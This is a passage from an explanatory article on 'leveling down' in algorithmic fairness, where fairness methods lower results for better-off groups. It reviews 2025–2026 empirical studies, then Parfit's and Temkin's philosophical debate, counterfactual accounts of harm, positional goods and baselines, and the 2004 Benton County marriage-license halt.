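Their own remedy was to generate more synthetic faces for the group on which the network was least accurate. This raised that group's accuracy from 90.14% to 90.36%. But the lower of the two groups' recall rates fell from 61.3% to 59.8%, and the recall gap grew from 12.5 to 14.3 points. Anyone choosing a method by the recall gap would have picked the penalty instead.

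### Tests from 2025 and 2026

These experiments used one main dataset and networks that are now old, so later tests are more relevant to current practice. Those tests confirm that better-off groups often do worse under fairness methods, but cases where every group does worse look less common than the 2022 results suggested.

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on 44 tasks that used tabular data, meaning records with columns such as age and income. The tasks included predicting credit risk, reoffending and healthcare needs. Depending on the method, the worse-off group's selection rate rose substantially in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and the better-off group's fell substantially in 31.3% to 62.5%. Methods that reduced the gap more tended to produce bigger gains and losses. The same pattern appears in the arithmetic example, where the program reverses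 uncertain decisions in both groups.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that much of the loss was unnecessary, although they call the pattern zero-sum. They applied the leading method only to the worse-off group and kept the original decisions for the better-off group. The worse-off group still gained. Accuracy was about the same as when they applied the method to everyone, and the overall selection rate was 0.01 higher on average, or one more person accepted per hundred. Unless an organization couldn't accept the additional person, the better-off group's losses were leveling down rather than a transfer. The approach requires giving the program each person's group, and Chen and colleagues present it as preliminary.

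In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared fairness methods on seven image datasets, two of them collections of skin-lesion photographs. They first tuned an ordinary network carefully, then checked whether each fairness method raised accuracy for both groups, raised it for one and lowered it for the other, or lowered it for both. Many of the methods didn't reliably beat the ordinary network. A combination of standard data augmentation techniques, which train the network on altered copies of its images, consistently reduced gaps without lowering overall performance. The choice of optimizer and learning rate also affected both fairness and accuracy, so a fairness method can look harmless because researchers compared it with a badly tuned network.

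Evidence from medical imaging is more mixed. *OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2025) describes leveling down as a frequent result of parity metrics in this field, but relies on earlier work for that claim. Russell also co-wrote the 2022 image study and the paper with the lung cancer example, so this isn't independent confirmation. *OxEnsemble* is mainly concerned with a shortage of data. Designers need held-out scans to detect and correct a gap, but holding out scans leaves fewer for training, and some groups have fewer than 100 positive cases. It therefore trains several classifiers, each with a different part of the data held out, and combines their predictions by vote. On three medical datasets, this gave better combinations of fairness and accuracy than existing methods.

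*FairLLaVA* (2026) tested models that interpret medical images and describe them in words. On one measure of report quality, some methods that weren't designed to reduce bias appeared fairer by age and race than the paper's own method, largely because they performed much worse overall. When the paper's method targeted several attributes together, it had the best overall performance on all four measures on a set of chest X-rays, so a smaller gap didn't have to come from worse reports.

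*Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) reports a milder result for software that rebuilds medical images before another program reads them. Reweighting and an equalized-odds constraint slightly reduced bias on chest X-rays while performance stayed mostly stable, but performance fell more on a set of brain scans. These results suggest that fairness methods don't always seriously reduce performance, though the improvements in fairness were also small.

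### How much of the loss is avoidable

Defenders of parity methods can reply that some loss is unavoidable with a given model and dataset. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) provide a way to test this in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*. They call a model Pareto efficient if no other model of the same type would do better for one group without doing worse for another. Ordinary training normally produces an efficient model because it minimizes the average error across all groups. A designer who starts from that model can't reduce Group B's error on the training data without increasing Group A's, unless they change the type of model or the data.

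The reply doesn't justify all the losses, because fairness penalties often produce inefficient models. Tanji and colleagues showed this with three samples of US employment data, with men and women as the groups. They trained a logistic regression many times while increasing a penalty for violating individual fairness, the idea that similar people should get similar predictions. The resulting models were far from the efficient ones, so a different model could have done better for at least one group without doing worse for the other. Logistic regressions have far less capacity than image networks, so overfitting by large networks can't be the only cause of avoidable losses.

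Whether the data and model are fixed depends on the case. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that an algorithm's designer can change the decision rule but not the risks in the population. A hospital may also be able to collect better data. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a disease that presents differently in men and women, so the usual health indicators are less informative for men. Collecting better indicators could raise men's recall without changing women's. Zietlow and colleagues recommend gathering more data on the group with the worst results, although this may take years when a disease is rare.

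Even if nothing can improve the program for Group B, Group A has to lose accuracy only if the rates must be equal. A minimum rate constraint requires each group to reach a stated floor. In the example with recall of 80% for Group A and 60% for Group B, Group A could keep its 80% recall under such a constraint.

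## The leveling-down objection to equality

Requiring equal rates across groups can make one group worse off without helping another. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether equality has any value in such a case. Parfit (1991) named this problem the leveling-down objection in *Equality or Priority?*.

The objection is aimed at people who think inequality is bad in itself. Parfit calls this view telic egalitarianism, from the Greek word for an end or goal. It holds that an outcome is in itself worse if some people are worse off than others, to which most defenders add "through no fault or choice of their own". Other people oppose inequality only for its effects, such as envy, conflict or the power it gives some people over others.

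### The case of the sighted and the blind

Suppose half of a population can see and the other half has been blind from birth. Medicine can't give anyone sight. A disaster then blinds everyone who could see. The objection has five steps:

1. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it makes an outcome better in at least one respect, however the inequality disappears.
2. Blinding the sighted half removes the inequality.
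3. So if inequality is bad in itself, the blinding makes the outcome better in one respect.
4. The blinding doesn't make the outcome better in any respect, because it harms half the people and helps nobody.
5. So inequality isn't bad in itself.

Steps 3 and 5 follow from the others, so a telic egalitarian has to reject step 1, 2 or 4. They could avoid step 2 by objecting only to unequal resources, such as money, and not to unequal health, but Parfit points out that a similar case arises if a disaster destroys everything that richer people have and poorer people lack. Step 1 is close to a definition of telic egalitarianism, so most of the dispute is about step 4.

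Parfit also discusses a case that sounds just as gruesome but doesn't raise this problem, because it involves a transfer rather than leveling down. Everyone is born a twin, with one of each pair sighted and the other blind, and surgeons always move one eye from the sighted twin to the blind one. Parfit is inclined to think this policy would be justified, because the blind twins gain their sight.

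### Better in one respect and better overall

In *Egalitarianism Defended*, Temkin (2003) accepts step 3 and rejects step 4. He thinks a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone is, because it is unfair to the blind. He doesn't think it would be better overall to blind everyone else, since equality isn't all that matters.

Philosophers call this the pluralist reply, because it relies on there being several values. To refute telic egalitarianism, critics therefore have to claim that the result of blinding people would have nothing good about it, not just that blinding them would be wrong. Temkin adds that pursuing freedom, justice or well-being alone would also have terrible implications.

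Pluralists still have to decide how much equality counts. Suppose everyone is at level 100 in one outcome, while in another half the people are at 100 and half at 200. Moderate egalitarians, as Parfit calls them, prefer the second because some people gain and nobody loses. Strong egalitarians think that great inequality can make such an outcome worse overall, in which case leveling everyone down to 100 would be an improvement. Moderates can still give equality enough weight to prefer everyone at 100 to half at 70 and half at 200, even though the better-off half gains more than three times what the other half loses.

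Parfit defends the moderate position by noting that when inequality harms nobody, it can grow large only if the better-off gain a lot. The loss of equality and the gain in well-being therefore rise roughly together, so a moderate can consistently say that the gain always outweighs the loss.

Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, argues that the objection still restricts pluralists if they measure inequality by adding up individual complaints. Suppose 1,000 people are at well-being level 100 and one person is at 101. Each of the 1,000 has a complaint of size 1. Lowering the one person to 100 removes one unit of well-being and 1,000 units of complaint. Leveling down is then better overall unless a unit of complaint counts for no more than a thousandth of a unit of well-being. With a million people at level 100, the limit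 is a millionth.

The result depends on how inequality and well-being are measured. If inequality is the average gap between any two people, and well-being is also an average, leveling down in this case is better overall only if inequality has more than half the weight of well-being, whatever the population size. Gap metrics resemble this second measure, since a 20-point gap is the same for a hundred applicants as for a million.

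### Can something be good if it is good for nobody?

One argument for step 4 appeals to the person-affecting premise, which holds that nothing is better in any respect unless it is better for someone. Leveling down seems to be better for no one, so under this premise it is not better in any respect. Parfit considers a person who does not know that others are better off. He says it would be better for that person to have what the others have, but no better for them if the others lost it. This sets aside cases where a loss does affect other people, for instance by improving their chances in a competition or by insulting the group it was meant to help.

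Temkin calls a version of the premise "the Slogan" and argues against it with a case about saints and sinners. Suppose the sinners live better than the saints. Making the sinners worse off wouldn't help the saints. Temkin thinks most people still find the original outcome worse in one respect, because the sinners don't get what they deserve. If they are right, an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone.

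The premise also has trouble with choices that determine who will exist. If a policy causes different people to be born, and their lives are worth living but worse than the lives others would have had, the policy may be worse for nobody. Some philosophers therefore adopt a wider premise that compares how well people fare in each outcome, whoever they are. Temkin lists Nils Holtug, Brett Doran and Campbell Brown among them. He agrees that this solves the problem of future people, but it doesn't help with the saints and sinners. Roger Crisp, another critic of egalitarianism, makes an exception for what people deserve, and Temkin asks why that should be the only one. If desert can matter apart from anyone's well-being, fairness between people might too.

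Temkin's argument removes a general reason for believing step 4, but it doesn't show that step 4 is false. Someone can think it bad for sinners to prosper and still see nothing good in universal blindness. Parfit also thinks the person-affecting premise is less convincing than the objection it is meant to support. In his view, the objection has great force but isn't decisive.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on people's reactions to particular cases. Temkin offers a case in favor of equality in which a few people find berries that make them immortal, while everyone else still dies. A child might complain that it's unfair that she has to die when her friend doesn't. Temkin thinks she would be right, although the berries harm nobody. He leaves open whether the world would be better overall without the berries.

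### Equality that has to benefit someone

Another reply is to change the theory of equality so that it never favors leveling down. Conditional egalitarians say that equality has value only when it benefits at least one person. Blinding the sighted benefits nobody, so on this view the equality it produces has no value.

Holtug has argued that this isn't a plausible escape from the objection. If one person is at 200 and another at 100, lowering the first to 100 has no value on the conditional view. Moving both to 101 does have value, because the second person gains one unit and closing the whole gap then counts in the change's favor. Anyone troubled by the first change will probably be troubled by the second, where one person loses 99 units so that another can gain one. The lung cancer example raised the same problem, because it combined a gain for one group with an unnecessary loss for another.

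Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen instead judge an outcome by its distance from the best equal distribution available. Suppose two people could share 300 units, so the ideal is 150 each. In a simplified version of this standard, an outcome of 200 and 100 leaves one person 50 units short. An outcome of 100 and 100 leaves both 50 short, so leveling down moves the outcome further from the ideal. The verdict depends on which distributions count as available, and treating a company's number of places as fixed raised the same difficulty.

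### Four views of the same outcome

Telic egalitarianism is only one reason to care about people who are worse off. Three other views avoid the objection in different ways.

Deontic egalitarians think inequality is unjust when it results from how people treat one another. They object to the treatment and do not claim that an equal outcome is better in itself. Parfit says they can hold that worse-off people have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down. However, a deontic view that includes a duty to treat people equally, whatever the result, could still require leveling down.

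The deontic view also covers fewer cases. Parfit imagines that someone is about to divide resources equally when a gust of wind scatters them unevenly. If the only reason for equal shares was to avoid favoritism, there is nothing to correct, because no one showed any. A diagnostic program can likewise produce unequal results without favoritism if a disease shows up less clearly on one group's scans. But a hospital chose to use the program, so the hospital's responsibility is harder to dismiss.

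On the priority view, helping people matters more the worse off they are, but their position relative to others doesn't matter. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. On this view, blinding the sighted is only a loss, because it doesn't help the people who were already blind.

Sufficiency is the view that people should have enough. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, repeat an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive and only 40 units exist. Equal shares of four would kill everyone, while unequal shares could save eight people. Among people who have enough, supporters of sufficiency see no special reason to favor whoever has less. Temkin disagrees, and gives the example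 of two daughters with excellent lives, one of whom finds a $20 bill on every weekly walk while the other never does. He would hide the next bill under his foot until the lucky daughter had passed.

| View | Is universal blindness better in any respect? | Is it better overall? |
|---|---|---|
| Telic egalitarianism | Yes, because it is more equal | No for moderates; strong egalitarians could say yes in some cases |
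| Deontic egalitarianism | No, because equality doesn't make an outcome better in itself | No |
| Priority | No | No |
| Sufficiency | No | No, and it is especially bad if sight is part of having enough |

The middle column may matter less than it seems. Brown has questioned what "better in a respect" means, and a simple calculation shows why the phrase is unclear. A supporter of the priority view might score an outcome by adding the square roots of people's levels, so that gains count for less as people become better off. Two people at 196 and 4 then score 14 + 2 = 16. If they shared the same total of 200 equally, both would be at 100 and the score would be 20. The actual score can therefore be written as 20 − 4, where 4 is the loss from inequality. Leveling down to 4 and 4 gives a score of 4, or 4 − 0. The score falls from 16 to 4, but the loss from inequality disappears.

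A supporter of the priority view will say that this loss is only a by-product of the arithmetic. An egalitarian could use the same formula and say that the loss is a real reduction in fairness. The two would rank every outcome identically and disagree only about whether leveling down is good in any respect. A hospital choosing between two programs needs only the ranking, so this disagreement wouldn't affect its choice.

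### From people's lives to error rates

Computer scientists have often adopted equality as a goal without taking a position in this debate. Mittelstadt and colleagues call the result "strict egalitarianism by default". They object that it oversimplifies equality to define fairness as narrowing the gaps between groups while keeping as much of the original accuracy as possible.

How strict the egalitarianism is depends on how designers use the metric. A gap metric by itself ranks models as someone who cared only about equality would. A hard limit on the gap comes first, and accuracy only decides among the models that meet it. No improvement in accuracy, however large, can then justify going over the limit. That is stricter than Parfit's strong egalitarianism, which lets a large enough benefit outweigh inequality. A penalty is closer to pluralism, because the model minimizes

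error + λ × gap

and λ sets how much error is worth accepting for a smaller gap. But error isn't the same as harm, as the cancer screening example showed. The formula also doesn't say what λ should be. Parfit makes the same point about pluralists, who have no principle for weighing equality against well-being and have to use their judgment.

Fairness measures that compare individuals can also allow leveling down. *Egalitarian Machine Learning* (Castro, O'Brien and Schwan, 2023) examines counterfactual fairness, which requires that a prediction about a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to a different group. A program that rejects everyone meets this requirement, just as it passes a name-swap test.

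### Is a gap bad when nobody can benefit from closing it?

Thomsen applies the objection to parity rules in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*. In his examples, a program classifies tumors as malignant or benign. Untreated malignant tumors are usually fatal, and treatment has severe side effects.

In one example, 50% of tumors are malignant in the majority group and 20% in the minority group. A perfect program would diagnose cancer at those rates and so fail demographic parity. With 100 patients in each group, equalizing the rates would require at least 30 wrong diagnoses. In a second example, the program is 99% accurate for the majority and 95% for the minority, and nobody can improve its accuracy for the minority. Equalizing accuracy would then mean misdiagnosing four more majority patients in every hundred. Thomsen sees no moral reason at all to make either change.

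His third example concerns the type of error. The program is equally accurate for both groups, but its mistakes are more often false alarms in the majority and missed cancers in the minority. Missed cancers are fatal only for majority patients. Designers could equalize the mix without changing the number of errors by replacing some of the majority's false alarms with missed cancers, but more people would die.

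Temkin could reply that equality still has some value in these cases. Thomsen answers that Temkin's kind of egalitarianism is about how people's whole lives compare, and error rates are often a poor guide to that. Suppose a program is more accurate for a group that is poorer and sicker than everyone else. Reducing its accuracy for that group would close the accuracy gap but widen the inequality between lives. A parity rule treats this the same as reducing accuracy for a privileged group, so even a committed egalitarian has reason to reject the rule as a general one. This argument is stronger than the examples alone because it doesn't depend on sharing Thomsen's reaction to them.

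Thomsen proposes that indirect discrimination by an algorithm is bad when it causes harm, which depends on what the designers could have done instead. In the example with 99% and 95% accuracy, there are three possibilities:

- **Better training could help the minority at no cost to the majority.** The program harms the minority patients it misdiagnoses unnecessarily.
- **Nothing could raise accuracy for the minority.** The program doesn't harm them in this way, although their results are worse.
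- **Accuracy for the minority could rise only if accuracy for the majority fell.** Someone has to decide whose errors matter more.

The method from Tanji and colleagues, described earlier, can help identify the first possibility.

Harm is harder to identify when places are limited. If a university admits exactly 100 students, retraining its admissions model changes who is refused but not how many. Thomsen responds that the same refusal can do more damage to some people and groups than to others, so changing who is refused can still change the total harm. An evaluator who uses this approach needs to know how vulnerable each group is, which error rates don't measure.

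A gap between groups can still be evidence of harm. Thomsen accepts that if tumors are equally likely to be malignant in both groups, different rates of diagnosis suggest that the program is making mistakes.

### Defending parity as a rule about treatment

Sune Holm defends parity criteria by reading them as deontic egalitarianism. On this reading, unequal error rates may show that a decision maker has treated groups unfairly, even if equally bad diagnoses would not be a better outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that the field deals with both comparative complaints, about being treated worse than others, and non-comparative ones. The deontic reading treats comparative complaints as a distinct concern.

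This argument supports measuring gaps more than it supports forcing them to zero. If worse-off patients have a claim to better diagnosis but no claim to worse diagnosis for others, a constraint that either change would satisfy goes beyond what they are owed. Anyone who defends the constraint in every case would have to say that unequal treatment is wrong even when the only remedy is to treat some people worse. That position faces much of the original objection, now as a question about what people should do.

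In separate work, Holm derives parity criteria from a principle of fairness proposed by the philosopher John Broome. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply that the principle calls for equal chances for individuals, which equal group rates can't guarantee. For example, a program might detect 80% of cancers in each of two groups. Every patient in one group could have an 80% chance of detection, while in the other, half the patients have a 100% chance and half have a 60% chance.

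### What equal group rates can show

Hertweck and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat group metrics as theories of distributive justice. Most such theories concern how individuals should fare. Real systems never match a theory's ideal exactly, and in their view a group metric tests whether the departures fall unfairly on certain groups.

They illustrate the difference with a teacher whose students all deserve a B, but who gives a B to everyone in one group and a C to everyone in the other. If the second group is small, grades overall hardly vary, and only a comparison of group averages reveals the bias. Conversely, a bank that decides loans by coin toss treats groups alike on average but gives equally deserving applicants different results.

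Both tests can still miss leveling down. If the teacher "corrects" the bias by giving everyone a C, the group averages match and equally deserving students get equal grades, yet every student gets less than they deserve. Parfit distinguishes comparative justice, which concerns how people are treated relative to one another, from non-comparative justice, which concerns whether each person gets what they are due. Giving everyone a C satisfies comparative justice but violates non-comparative justice, and an equality metric can detect only comparative injustice. Hertweck and colleagues recognize that leveling down remains a risk even when the ideal is sufficiency, if the test is whether equal shares of each group have enough. A designer could pass that test by reducing the share of people who have enough in every group.

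Weerts and colleagues argue that whether a metric is justified depends on what caused the gap between groups and on how predictions affect the people they concern. If managers have underrated everyone in one group by about the same amount, lowering that group's cutoff in proportion to the bias can correct the error. In that case, equal selection rates could be a reasonable measure if the groups are in fact equally qualified.

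The same metric can do harm when predictions have a different effect. Weerts and colleagues imagine a group at higher risk of a deadly disease because its members live in areas with little affordable, nutritious food. Demographic parity would add to the harm from this injustice, even though the injustice might seem to favor using it. Equal rates of diagnosis would mean diagnosing fewer people in that group and depriving some of them of preventive treatment.

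The setting also matters when a method lowers accuracy for the better-off group. In hiring, Weerts and colleagues think past injustice might give other applicants a claim to the positions this group loses, though they question whether random decisions are a proportionate way to free those positions. In disease detection, lowering one group's accuracy benefits nobody else, so the only remaining reason to do it is equality for its own sake.

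## When losing an advantage is a harm or an injustice

Losing an advantage raises three questions, which can have different answers: whether the group is worse off, whether it was entitled to what it lost, and whether taking it away was justified. Some people will say that a group loses nothing important when extra places it got only because of past injustice go to others, but that treats these questions as one. A manager's nephew who loses a job he got through favoritism is worse off, but he had no right to the job. A patient whose hospital cancels her scan to treat an emergency had a claim to the appointment, but the hospital may still have been right to cancel it. It can also be wrong to remove an advantage that nobody deserved, if removing it helps no one.

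### Worse off than what?

A baseline is the state against which a group's gain or loss is measured. The company with 130 places had a program that accepted 80 of 100 applicants from Group A and 50 of 100 from an equally qualified Group B, and later accepted 65 from each. Suppose that the original program would have accepted 72 from Group A and 58 from Group B if each applicant's group had been hidden from it. Suppose also that Group B's members went to underfunded schools, and that with equal schooling the best 130 applicants would have included 60 from Group A and 70 from Group B.

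| Baseline | Places at baseline (A, B) | Change in A at 65 | Change in B at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous system | 80, 50 | −15 | +15 |
| The same system with group information hidden | 72, 58 | −7 | +7 |
| A decision by the relevant merits | 65, 65 | 0 | 0 |
| A world without past discrimination | 60, 70 | +5 | −5 |

So the same 65 places are a large loss for Group A, a smaller loss, no loss, or an advantage it still holds, depending on the baseline. An evaluator can find the first two baselines by running the programs, although the second may still contain some favoritism if postcodes or school names reveal the group. The third requires knowing who was truly qualified. The fourth is mostly guesswork because nobody can observe how the applicants would have turned out in a fairer society.

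Determining whether Group A is worse off than it was requires a comparison with the previous system. Someone who says that Group A lost nothing because it merited only 65 places is making a claim about entitlement. It is clearer to report the loss of 15 places first and then argue about whether Group A had a claim to them.

The choice of baseline matters in practice when designers build one into a rule. Baumann proposes combining equality with a separate baseline threshold for each group, which prevents leveling down the better-off group. But if Group A's threshold is its old 80 places, only 50 of the 130 remain for Group B, and the old distribution becomes permanent. A threshold of 65 would allow the full correction.

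### The counterfactual account of harm

Philosophers of harm face the same choice. On the counterfactual account, as Hanna puts it in *Harm* (2015), an event harms someone overall if it makes things go worse for them, on the whole, than they otherwise would have gone. In *What it means for an event to harm* (2024), Zhou defends the rival view that an event harms a person if it causes them to be worse off than before.

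Whether a rejected job applicant was harmed can depend on whether we compare her situation with her past or with what would otherwise have happened. Suppose the new program rejects a woman from Group A who has never worked at the company. The rejection leaves her employment as it was the day before, but she would have had a job under the old program, so the change harmed her on the counterfactual account. Because each round has different applicants, a fall in Group A's hiring rate over time does not show that any one person became worse off.

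Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the counterfactual account into a measure. They compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as a placebo or standard care:

harm = outcome under the default − actual outcome, or zero if that is negative

Benefit is how much better off someone is than they would have been otherwise, and the average change in outcomes equals expected benefit minus expected harm. In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% survive, 30 percentage points more than without treatment. But the first has a benefit of 30 points and no harm, while the second has a benefit of 40 points and a harm of 10, because one patient in ten dies who would have lived without treatment.

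Group rates can hide harm in the same way. Group A's net loss of 15 places could consist of 35 people losing places and 20 gaining them, which would make the harm 35. Doctors can't observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so they need a causal model to estimate harm. But someone evaluating a decision program can run the old and new versions on the same files. This shows which decisions changed, though not what happened to people afterwards.

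Critics of the counterfactual account rely mainly on two kinds of case. One is preemption, where something else would have caused the same damage. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) describe a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp where rebels were about to kill everyone anyway. The refugees are no worse off than they would have been otherwise, yet the bombing seems to harm them. Likewise, a program that wrongly rejects a qualified woman seems to harm her even if a prejudiced manager would have rejected her instead.

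The other kind of case involves failing to help, and it matters more for lost advantages. Klocksiem (2022), in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*, gives the example of Batman not buying Robin a set of golf clubs. Robin is worse off than if Batman had bought them, but Batman hasn't harmed him. A company that stops adding points to Group A's scores could say that it, too, has only stopped providing a benefit. Klocksiem responds by separating whether a harm exists from who is responsible for it. Thieme, in *The question-centered account of harm and benefit*, would instead judge an act against the alternatives relevant in the situation. The philosopher Ben Bradley called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and gave up on the concept.

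Beckers and colleagues keep the concept of harm but accept that it requires a default level of well-being, and that people may disagree about what the default should be. In one of their examples, a hospital's program reads brain scans better than humans do overall but misses one patient's operable tumor, and the patient dies. The family compares the program's result with what a human reader would probably have found. The hospital says that using the program was the best policy, so the result should be compared with what could have happened under that policy. A definition of harm makes it explicit that they disagree about the default, but it can't determine which default is right.

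### Goods whose worth depends on what others have

The opera singer Maria Callas demanded that any opera house pay her one dollar more than its next-highest-paid singer. *Priority and Position* (Freiman, 2014) uses this story to introduce positional goods, whose value to their owner depends on how much other people have. Another singer could become the highest paid only if Callas lost that position.

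Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue that education, health and wealth are partly positional. In the job market, a degree is worth more when fewer competitors have a better one. If nobody could take a doctorate, people with master's degrees would win more jobs without knowing any more than before. Leveling down education could therefore make less-educated people better off in absolute terms. Anyone who gives priority to the worse off has a reason to favor it, even if they see no value in equality itself. A summary of the argument in *More on Positional Goods* (2004) adds a second possible reason, the value of fair competition. The change would transfer jobs from some people to others, and Freiman notes that Brighouse and Swift aren't defending changes that harm some people and benefit none.

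Their argument applies to a shortlist. Suppose the company's program only chooses whom to interview for 13 jobs, and everyone interviewed has the same chance of getting one.

| Interviewed (A, B) | Chance of a job per interview | Expected jobs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 50 | 10% | 8, 5 |
| 80, 80 | 8.1% | 6.5, 6.5 |
| 50, 50 | 13% | 6.5, 6.5 |

Cutting Group A's interviews to 50 has the same effect on who gets hired as raising Group B's to 80. Either change shifts an expected 1.5 jobs from Group A to Group B. An evaluator who counts only interviews would condemn the first change as leveling down, since nobody in Group B gets another interview, and praise the second as leveling up.

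If a cancer detection program's recall for Group A falls from 80% to 60%, a correct diagnosis is worth no more to a patient in Group B than before. The two groups compete only if a later resource, such as follow-up scans, is scarce. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention a health authority that can afford to screen only a fixed share of the population. Flagging fewer people from Group A could then help Group B, provided the hospital gives the freed appointments to Group B.

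Freiman replies to Brighouse and Swift that many of these goods aren't truly positional. He argues that a good is positional only if increasing its supply can't make it more valuable to people with less of it unless their rank changes. Education doesn't meet this condition. Suppose Donna, who has a doctorate, beats Mary, who has a master's, to a research job. Donna then cures cancer, gets new funding and hires Mary for a better job than the one Mary lost. Mary still has less education than Donna, but her degree has become more useful. Every good, even apples, looks positional at a single moment, because a rich shopper can outbid a poor one for whatever is on sale that day, but the supply of both apples and jobs can grow over time.

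He accepts that a good could still be positional in practice if growth helps too slowly, but doubts that education is such a good. He cites an estimate that each year of schooling adds 0.58 percentage points to economic growth. If growth fell from 3% to 2.42%, a worker starting on $20,000 would lose nearly $400,000 over a 50-year career. He also expects that if degrees stopped distinguishing people, they would find other ways to stand out, perhaps through chess or athletics, which probably do less to create jobs than education does. He calls these points suggestive and says that a firm conclusion would need details of the policy and the period.

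The reply is much stronger against lowering a whole country's schooling than against changing a shortlist. Freiman grants that Donna's doctorate hurts Mary's chances of getting any job they are both competing for at the time. An applicant who needs work this month gains nothing from jobs that may appear in ten years, and the company has 13 jobs to fill. But his point about substitutes also applies to shortlists. If a company made its program's scores less informative, hiring managers might rely more on something else, such as the name of an applicant's university.

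### Can an undeserved advantage simply be withdrawn?

Calling an advantage undeserved can mean that a group didn't deserve to do better than others, or that it didn't deserve its results at all. A white patient has done nothing to earn a more reliable scan than a Black patient gets. But he may be ill, so he has a claim to a competent diagnosis regardless of how anyone else fares. The 15 extra places in the hiring example are harder to defend, since equally qualified people in Group B had an equal claim to them.

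People can also acquire claims by relying on what an institution has told them. Suppose a bank confirms in writing that a customer qualifies for a mortgage, and she gives up her rented apartment. The bank then discovers that its program favored her group. She didn't deserve the higher score, but she acted reasonably on the bank's word, so her expectation was legitimate in a way that a mere hope would not be. That is a reason to honor her offer or compensate her. It isn't a reason to keep favoring her group, or any form of discrimination could protect itself by lasting long enough. Most applicants also have no idea how a program scores them, so a hidden advantage gives them little to rely on. (Whether the law would protect them is a separate question.)

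Some apparent advantages make up for earlier disadvantages. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that equal treatment can make an existing disadvantage worse, so favoring the disadvantaged group may be necessary. If the company in the example added points for applicants from underfunded schools, a comparison with group information hidden would show favoritism toward Group B. But Group B's members might still be worse off than they would have been without past discrimination. This defense requires someone to check that the help goes to people who were disadvantaged and is about the right size. An unplanned preference, such as the one some language models show for Black names, comes with no such check.

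Withdrawing an advantage is hardest to justify when the advantage makes nobody else worse off. Arneson (2014) thinks it would ordinarily be unfair to refuse someone an improvement that leaves everyone else no worse off, and calls the reply that it would increase inequality "no answer at all". Arneson admits that this argument assumes equality has no value in itself, so it won't persuade an egalitarian who rejects the leveling-down objection. But even that egalitarian needs to appeal to equality or some other good to justify taking the advantage away, because the fact that nobody earned it removes one reason for keeping it but isn't a reason to destroy it.

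### Privilege and pressure

One reason Mittelstadt and colleagues consider for lowering a better-off group's results is to remove entrenched privilege. If a college admits only people with degrees from men's schools and then drops the requirement, men lose an advantage they were not entitled to. Barring men from degree programs would go too far. Most of their examples involve scarce goods, so they are transfers between groups rather than leveling down.

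*When Equality Leaves Everyone Worse Off* (Brake, 2004) describes a case closer to pure leveling down. Top US college football teams often spend the night before home games in a hotel, usually because the players are thought to be hard to control otherwise. Giving female athletes hotel rooms for the same reason would make little sense. Brake would instead hold all athletes responsible for their own behavior. This reasoning works when the benefit rests on a bad assumption. It doesn't extend to the vote or to tumor detection, which are worth having whether or not others have them.

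The second reason is to pressure an institution to change. Benton County, Oregon, had planned to start issuing marriage licenses to same-sex couples on March 24, 2004. Two days earlier, its commissioners voted to stop issuing licenses to anyone until the courts ruled. Mittelstadt and colleagues adopt Brake's reading that this was a temporary tactic to hasten equal marriage and that gay and lesbian people understood it as support.

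Press reports from the time describe a less voluntary decision. *Benton stops all marriage licensing* (Larabee and Mapes, 2004) reported that the state's attorney general had told the county in writing that he would take legal action unless it postponed the same-sex licenses. The Advocate's *Oregon county postpones issuing gay marriage licenses* (2004) reported that supporters of gay marriage were disappointed, and quoted a campaign leader who said that the commissioners "felt they had no choice". But the attorney general had asked only for a halt to same-sex licenses, and the county itself decided to stop issuing licenses to everyone else.

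Commissioner Jay Dixon told Larabee and Mapes that the halt "won't hurt anybody", because couples could get licenses in other counties. Whether he was right depends on the baseline. Opposite-sex couples lost a convenience compared with the month before, while same-sex couples lost nothing, since Benton County had never given them licenses. But same-sex couples lost a great deal compared with the county's announced plan. The ACLU's *Oregon Court Says State Cannot Discriminate Against Same-Sex Couples* describes Walter Frankel and Curtis Kiefer, who had been together for 23 years and planned to get their license there.

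If the aim was to speed up change, there is little sign that it worked. Oregon voters banned same-sex marriage in November 2004, and in 2005 the state's supreme court voided the roughly 3,000 licenses that Multnomah County had issued to same-sex couples. Same-sex couples could not marry in Oregon until a federal court struck down the ban in 2014.

Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could use the same tactic by lowering a model's accuracy for the better-off group, often the largest group of customers, so that the model couldn't be sold until it worked acceptably for everyone. But they think the two justifications rarely fit machine learning in practice. Both depend on a goal that someone has chosen and defended for a particular setting, whereas developers usually treat fairness as a standard mathematical problem. Most algorithmic leveling down is unintentional and unnoticed,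 so it can't put pressure on anyone. A classifier also has no information about how many jobs or scans are available, so it can't distinguish a transfer from leveling down. And a fairness constraint has to be met with the data at hand, which excludes remedies such as collecting better data or paying for more screening. Mittelstadt and colleagues don't rule out a deliberate policy of lowering results for historically advantaged groups across a whole sector.

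A simpler objection to using the tactic in medicine is that a patient whose cancer a weakened program misses may not know that anything went wrong, whereas couples in Benton County could drive to the next county for a license. Developers who want to force a hospital to act can publish the gap or refuse to release the program, without deliberately giving anyone a worse diagnosis.

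## How courts choose between extending a benefit and withdrawing it

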